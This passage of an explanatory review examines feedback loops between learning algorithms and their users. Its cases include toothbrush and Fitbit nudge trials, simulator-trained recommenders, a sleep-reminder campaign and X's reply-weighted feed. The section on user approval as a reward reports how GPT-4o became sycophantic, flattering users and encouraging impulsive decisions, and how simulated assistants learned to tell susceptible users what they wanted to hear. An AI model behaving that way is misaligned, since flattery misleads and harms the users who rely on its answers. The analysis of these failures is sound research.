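To model such changes, developers would need records that follow the same people over time. WildChat has a rudimentary way to link a user's conversations, because it includes an encrypted internet address for each one. Suh and colleagues used these addresses only to keep all of a user's conversations in either the training data or the test data. The addresses could also help show how users change from one conversation to the next, although people share addresses and move between them. Any change found this way would still be a response to the older assistants in those records.

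## Field trials and deployed systems

A field trial can last long enough for people to tire of an agent or form a habit, but the agent's developers usually have to choose the algorithm before the trial starts. Trella and colleagues call such design decisions a "one-way door", because changing the algorithm during a registered clinical trial would jeopardise the trial's validity.

### Prompting people to brush their teeth

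Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, paired with an electric toothbrush that records how long and how hard they brush. Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, a learning algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging prompt. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the algorithm's design.

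The algorithm is a contextual bandit based on linear regression. Each participant provides only 140 decisions, brushing varies greatly between sessions, and the software has to run unattended. The researchers did not expect enough data to model how each prompt changes the user's future state. Because a plain bandit ignores later effects, they added a penalty for expected later harm to the reward.

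Brushing quality *Q* is the brushing time in seconds, minus the time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm's reward is *Q* − *C*, where *C* is a cost for burden and habituation. The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. Otherwise it depends on the past week's brushing and on the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, with the latest ones counting most. The researchers planned these values:

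| Recent share of decisions with a prompt | Cost of another prompt, good brusher | Cost of another prompt, other users |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Over 80% | 200 | 100 |

A good brusher is someone whose recent brushing quality (*Q*) averages above 111 seconds. Because *Q* cannot exceed 180 seconds, a penalty of 200 for prompting such a person again outweighs any immediate benefit.

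Trella and colleagues chose these costs by simulating the trial before running it. They used data from 13 people in an earlier study and fitted a model for each person that first draws whether the person brushes and then for how long. Because these people had received no messages, the researchers had to assume how messages would affect brushing and how users would habituate to them. If a simulated user has received too many messages, the program multiplies the effect of later ones by 0.8, 0.5 or 0, depending on the version. It checks again a week later and restores the full effect if the messages have become less frequent.

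Each simulated trial had 72 users, drawn with repeats from the 13 models. The algorithm without a cost term did worst in all three versions, even though the researchers judged every algorithm on brushing quality alone. But the simulator and the cost term used the same thresholds for "too many messages", and every version included habituation. The result therefore shows that the penalty helps if people tire of messages at about the point the researchers expected, but not how much it would reduce brushing quality if people never tired of them.

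### Checking whether the algorithm had learned

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 10,000 decisions for the 72 patients whose data the system saved correctly. Every Sunday the algorithm updated a single model using all participants' data. It then decided at random whether to send each prompt, with a higher probability of sending it when the model rated a prompt as more likely to help.

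Over the trial, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose in some situations. The algorithm may have learned that prompts helped there, or the rise may have been due to chance, because the algorithm's random choices affect which data it collects. To check, the researchers built a new simulator from the trial's data, removed the effect of prompts in one situation and reran the algorithm 500 times. If the estimates rose as much in these reruns as in the real trial, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

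They did this for 16 situations and highlight three. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning for people who had brushed well, received more prompts and opened the app. In the third situation, a morning after poor brushing and several prompts, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose during the trial, but it rose just as much in reruns where prompts had no effect.

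The first two situations differ in time of day, brushing, recent prompts and app use, so comparing them cannot show that frequent prompts caused habituation. The algorithm's estimates also change as data accumulate, even if participants respond as before. The algorithm made the decisions for every participant, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved brushing.

Trella and colleagues also used the new simulator to test whether pooling all participants' data had been worthwhile. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. They conclude that pooling was worth it, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has no practical importance. Their backup plans mattered more. The learning service failed twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 or 24 participants in each failure. Participants' phones already held a schedule of prompts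 for the rest of the trial, so the app kept using the latest schedule it had.

The registry entry in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a controlled trial, now under way, with a planned enrolment of 230 people and a completion date of September 2027. All participants use the toothbrush and an app, but only one group receives personalised coaching. The trial can show whether the coaching as a whole works, but not how much the learning algorithm contributes. The first trial timed its messages using the brushing times participants had reported. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli (2026) found that adapting the timing to the user gave better coverage than fixed times based on what users said, and preliminary results from an ongoing randomised trial agree.

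### Daily nudges for Fitbit users

A much larger trial had the comparison groups that the first Oralytics trial lacked. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages, and the other three received one a day encouraging them to walk. The theme and time of each message were chosen at random for one group, from each person's answers to an initial survey for another, and by a learning algorithm for the third.

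The algorithm was again a contextual bandit, this time using decision trees to predict the reward of each of 12 combinations of theme and time. The researchers chose a bandit because it responds quickly to changes in a user's situation and needs little computation. The reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual level. It included no penalty for burdening the user, and the algorithm did not have the option of sending no message. To limit habituation, the system drew each message at random from a collection of about 155.

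The table shows how much more the learning algorithm's group increased its daily steps from the month before the trial than each of the other groups did.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Nudges based on the survey | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

Lee and colleagues had chosen four comparisons in month 2 as their main test, and none was statistically significant. The comparison with no nudges was significant in both months, but it was not one of the four. An extra 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial. Random nudges had no detectable effect in either month, so a daily message alone was apparently not enough to make people walk more.

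Lee and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because the reward ignored everything after 24 hours. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the advantage shrank at all is weak. In a model of the daily data, the advantage over the group without nudges fell by 0.6 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4 to a rise of 2.2. The comparison between months also mixes two processes. By the second month, people had had more time to tire of the messages, while the algorithm, retrained every week, had more data and may have been choosing better messages. Keeping some participants on an early version of the policy would have separated the two processes.

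The researchers also attribute the algorithm's success to its ability to adapt to changing circumstances, which the fixed survey rule could not do. However, the three features that most influenced its choices were the person's steps before the trial, weight and age, none of which changed during the trial. The algorithm may have worked mainly by learning which messages suit which kinds of people. A rule fitted once to the first month's data and then left unchanged might have done as well.

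Two further details make the size of the effect uncertain. Only 57% of those enrolled met the conditions for the analysis, which included wearing the device often enough in both months, and the data were not missing completely at random. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the algorithm's nudges were chosen at random. Its definition gives 70% to 80%, but its explanation implies 20% to 30%. If the higher figure is right, the learned choices may have been considerably more effective than the group's average suggests.

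### Recommenders that practised on simulated users

Unlike the two health algorithms, two well-known recommenders learned their policies in simulators. Both used deep reinforcement learning. Companies have far more records than health researchers, and a poor recommendation from a company's system does less harm than a poor medical one.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built simulated customers from hundreds of millions of records of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. One network generated customers and their search requests. The researchers then used adversarial imitation to train the simulated customers to respond to pages of products as real ones had. The agent learned to rank products using only this simulator. To stop it from exploiting the simulator's mistakes, the researchers reduced its reward whenever its actions were more extreme than those in the records. In a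 live test, its policy brought in over 2% more revenue than one trained by supervised learning.

Spotify researchers took a similar approach in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023). They trained a model of how listeners respond to songs, then trained an agent to build playlists for the simulated listeners. The agent outperformed baseline methods in live tests, and the simulator's scores for different policies correlated strongly with the live results. Such a correlation helps researchers choose which policies to test live, but it does not mean that the simulator predicts the size of the gain, since a simulator that doubled every gain would still have a perfect correlation.

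In both cases the simulator was good enough to find a better policy. But an agent can improve its performance just by choosing better among things people already like, so neither result is evidence that the agent changed anyone's tastes or that the simulator would have predicted such a change.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms provides some of the most detailed evidence of a feedback loop outside the laboratory. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a bonus to the scores of the reminder videos, which made them more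 likely to appear. The bonus ended once a reminder had appeared in that user's feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder. The second column of the table compares everyone in the two groups. The third estimates the effect on people who received a reminder only because of the campaign, assuming that the campaign affected users only through reminders.

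| Outcome | Whole group, campaign week | People reached because of the campaign | Whole group, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +2.2% | +13.5% | about +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1 to 6 |
| Time in the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +92.9% | +3.6% to +6.9% in weeks 1 to 8 |

A bonus campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing increased it, and the effect lasted for at least eight weeks after the bonus ended. The bonus did not affect time spent on live streams, and total use stayed the same among people who never opened the app at night.

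Luo and colleagues explain this as *forced exploration*. Suppose the recommender underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It shows few of them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The system may be performatively stable, because retraining on its own data doesn't change it. The campaign made it show something it would otherwise have left out. The user's response became new training data, and the recommender then chose videos that suited the user better.

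The main evidence is that treated users' feeds changed in the eight weeks after the campaign, with relatively more videos about games, anime and sports, and fewer about books, cars and farming. Of 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most. Users also watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but this increase was unrelated to how close a category was to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had simply advertised celebrities, the two changes should have followed the same pattern.

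Some details fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the later weeks, from 2.03% to about 2.04% of recommendations, while games rose by 3.9%. If the system had discovered a hidden liking for celebrity content, one would expect that category to change the most. The researchers also predicted the strongest response among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

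A change in people's habits could also explain part of the result. The recommender takes the time of day into account, and it may show more games and anime to late-night viewers than to daytime viewers. If the campaign got some people into the habit of staying up, their feeds would change even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habit should repeat old viewing patterns, but a habit of watching at a new time doesn't have to repeat them.

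The platform could have separated the explanations by restoring half of the treated users' profiles to their state before the campaign and excluding those users' campaign data from later training. If late-night viewing had stayed high in that half too, the users themselves would have changed. If it had returned to normal there but not in the other half, the campaign data would have been the cause. The experiment establishes that the campaign had a lasting effect, but without such a test it is only likely that the recommender's learning sustained it.

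The recommender that Luo and colleagues describe predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether they will like or share it, then ranks the videos by a weighted score. Regularly retraining it on the results is enough to create the loop, even without reinforcement learning.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

A recommender can also misinterpret the responses it already gets. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds, one of posts from accounts they followed and one of posts the algorithm had selected.

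Posts from followed accounts generally matched the participants' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. Replies may explain why. The researchers write in Stuff that people mostly respond by liking posts, and that many of the posts they engage with match their values. But when people reply, it is often to a post that clashes with their values, and the algorithm gives replies much more weight. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If each reply counted 14 times as much as any other interaction, replies would outweigh all other interactions combined.

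Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the researchers' own account is narrower and applies mainly to replies. The difference affects the remedy, because a feed based on engagement would always favour conflict if people preferred it in general, whereas the platform can give replies less weight if they are the problem.

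X seems to have done something similar. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, told users in August 2026 that when people replied angrily to posts, X had shown them more of the same content. The company had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which he said had reduced such content by an order of magnitude. His statement supports the proposed mechanism, although X has an interest in presenting the problem as solved.

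The study was observational. It did not change anyone's replies to see whether the feed changed afterwards, so the complete loop is inferred from its parts. It also provides no evidence that people's values or tempers changed. Someone could reply to infuriating posts at the same rate as before while the algorithm, learning from those replies, supplied more of them. As on the video platform, a model that predicts replies and a score that rewards them would be enough to produce this effect, without any planning for future rewards.

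A randomised experiment does provide evidence that a feed can change its users. Nature Asia reports that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithmic feed made people engage more, give higher priority to conservative policies and follow more conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on people's views or whom they followed.

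This asymmetry may arise because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so those accounts also fill their chronological feed. A change in people would then persist through the record of whom they follow. The asymmetry might also arise because users had chosen their feed setting before the experiment, so the people who could have the algorithm switched on were different from those who could have it switched off. The experiment compared two kinds of feed, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the algorithm's continued learning about each person.

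Users can also change how they respond once they learn how an algorithm uses their responses. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, people used the "like" button more when they had read that it mattered more. A user of X who learns that replies attract similar posts may stop replying to posts they hate, or may share screenshots of them elsewhere to complain. The algorithm would then receive different data even though the user's opinions had not changed. A model trained on the old replies would make wrong predictions about such users until it had learned from their new behaviour, and by then they might have adapted again.

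### User approval as a reward

The case of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, involved reinforcement learning directly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

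OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved more recent data and the model's memory of users, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

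Before OpenAI released the new model, automated evaluations looked good and users in small live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release and later called that the wrong decision.

The case resembles the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which assistants trained on approval learned to tell susceptible users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI used ratings from real people, so an unrealistic simulated user cannot have been the cause. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated their effect, so its size is unknown.

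OpenAI described a change in the model, not a lasting change in its users. The problem could arise without people becoming fonder of flattery, because some of them already rewarded it. The feedback loop was also slower than in a system that learns continuously, because OpenAI trained the new model on people's ratings of earlier models' answers before releasing it to users. If the update had stayed in place, users' reactions to it could have entered the next round of training.

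### What randomising individuals leaves out

OpenAI's live tests compared people who had the new model with people who did not. Companies and health researchers often rely on such experiments because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand. But comparing individuals can miss effects that take time to appear or that spread from one person to another.

A short test can favour the worse policy, as it did in the reminder model, and real people may adapt much more slowly than in that model. Participants used the algorithm for 60 days in the Fitbit trial and 70 in the toothbrush trial, but a loss of trust or skill might take years. A longer test helps only if the groups stay separate, and the comparison ends once a company gives a successful update to everybody. Keeping a small group on the old system for a year or more would preserve the comparison, although that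 group would miss any real improvements.

Effects that spread are harder to detect, because they reach the comparison group too. Suppose a change to a recommender alters a user's viewing time by *d* if that user receives it, and also alters everyone's viewing time by *sp*, where *p* is the proportion of users who receive it. This shared effect could arise because the system trains on everybody's data, or because people send each other videos. Viewing time changes by *d* + *sp* for treated users and by *sp* for the others, so the experiment measures the difference, *d*. Giving the change to everyone would alter each user's viewing time by *d* + *s*.

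If *d* is 2%, the experiment shows a gain of 2% whatever the value of *s*, but a full launch produces a gain of 5% if *s* is 3% and a loss of 1% if *s* is −3%. Adding more users makes the estimate of *d* more precise but provides no information about *s*.

Luo and colleagues discuss this problem in the sleep-reminder experiment. The platform's recommender learns partly from pooled data, so the campaign may also have changed the feeds of users outside it. They point out that only 10% of users were in the campaign and that each person's own history influences their feed most, so the comparison group was probably not affected much. They also expect any spillover to have moved both groups in the same direction, which would make their estimates too low. This is reasonable for the mechanism they propose, but other shared effects could work in the opposite direction. For example, video makers might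 respond to the new demand with content that some viewers find tiresome.

When an algorithm in the health trials learns from the pooled data of all participants, one person's response affects the messages that others receive later. Lee and colleagues warn that their model of the daily data treats participants as independent, so it may overstate the certainty of the learning algorithm's results. A second run of the same trial could also produce a different policy, and researchers cannot tell from one run how much policies would vary.

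Researchers can measure shared effects by randomising whole groups, such as towns or communities whose members rarely interact with outsiders. A platform can also run two copies of its recommender, each learning only from its own users. This keeps the training data separate, but users of one copy can still influence users of the other unless the platform also assigns friends to the same copy. Either design reduces precision. Researchers comparing 20 towns have only 20 independent units, however many people live in them, so they could easily miss a 2% change that they would detect by comparing 200,000 individuals.
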